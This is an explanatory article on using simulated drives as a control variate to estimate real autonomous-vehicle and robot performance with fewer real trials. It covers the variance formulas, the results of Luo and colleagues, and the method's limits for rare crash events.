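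Statisticians call the simulated measurement a control variate. For n pairs and k extra simulated drives, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

Fᵢ is the measurement from a real drive, Gᵢ is the one from its simulated copy, and G′ⱼ is the one from an extra simulated drive. The best value of β is

β = [k/(k + n)] × Cov(G, F) / Var(G)

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms. If it added 5 metres to every distance, both simulated averages would rise by the same amount and the estimate would not change. What matters is the correlation ρ between the real and simulated measurements, as the variance of the estimate shows:

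Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)] × Var(F)

With unlimited simulated drives, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving at intersections, using 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 extra simulated drives. Their simulator rebuilt recorded scenes with a neural network, and its measurements correlated very closely with the real ones. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the method cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have required 807 real drives instead of 138. The method also worked well for the car's average distance from the centre of its lane.

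The method barely helped at first with a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. The correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a model that predicted the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 and reduced the variance by about 6%, after accounting for the pairs used for training.

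The method assumes that the real and simulated drives come from the same mix of situations. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often false, because developers prefer to collect interesting or dangerous scenes. They also say that an average may miss rare but serious failures.

The driving tests measured distances and lane position, not crashes. Every drive has a closest distance, so 138 drives provide 138 useful values. If crashes are measured instead and none of the 138 drives has one, every Fᵢ is zero, and so are the estimated covariance and β. The estimated crash rate is then zero no matter how many crashes occur in simulation.

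Even with enough real crashes, the benefit of simulation might be modest. If a simulator reproduced 60% of real crashes, and 60% of its simulated crashes also happened in reality, the correlation between simulated and real crashes would be about 0.6, because crashes are rare. Unlimited simulation would then reduce the real driving required by 36%. At two crashes per million miles, estimating the rate to within about 20% would take 32 million real miles instead of 50 million.
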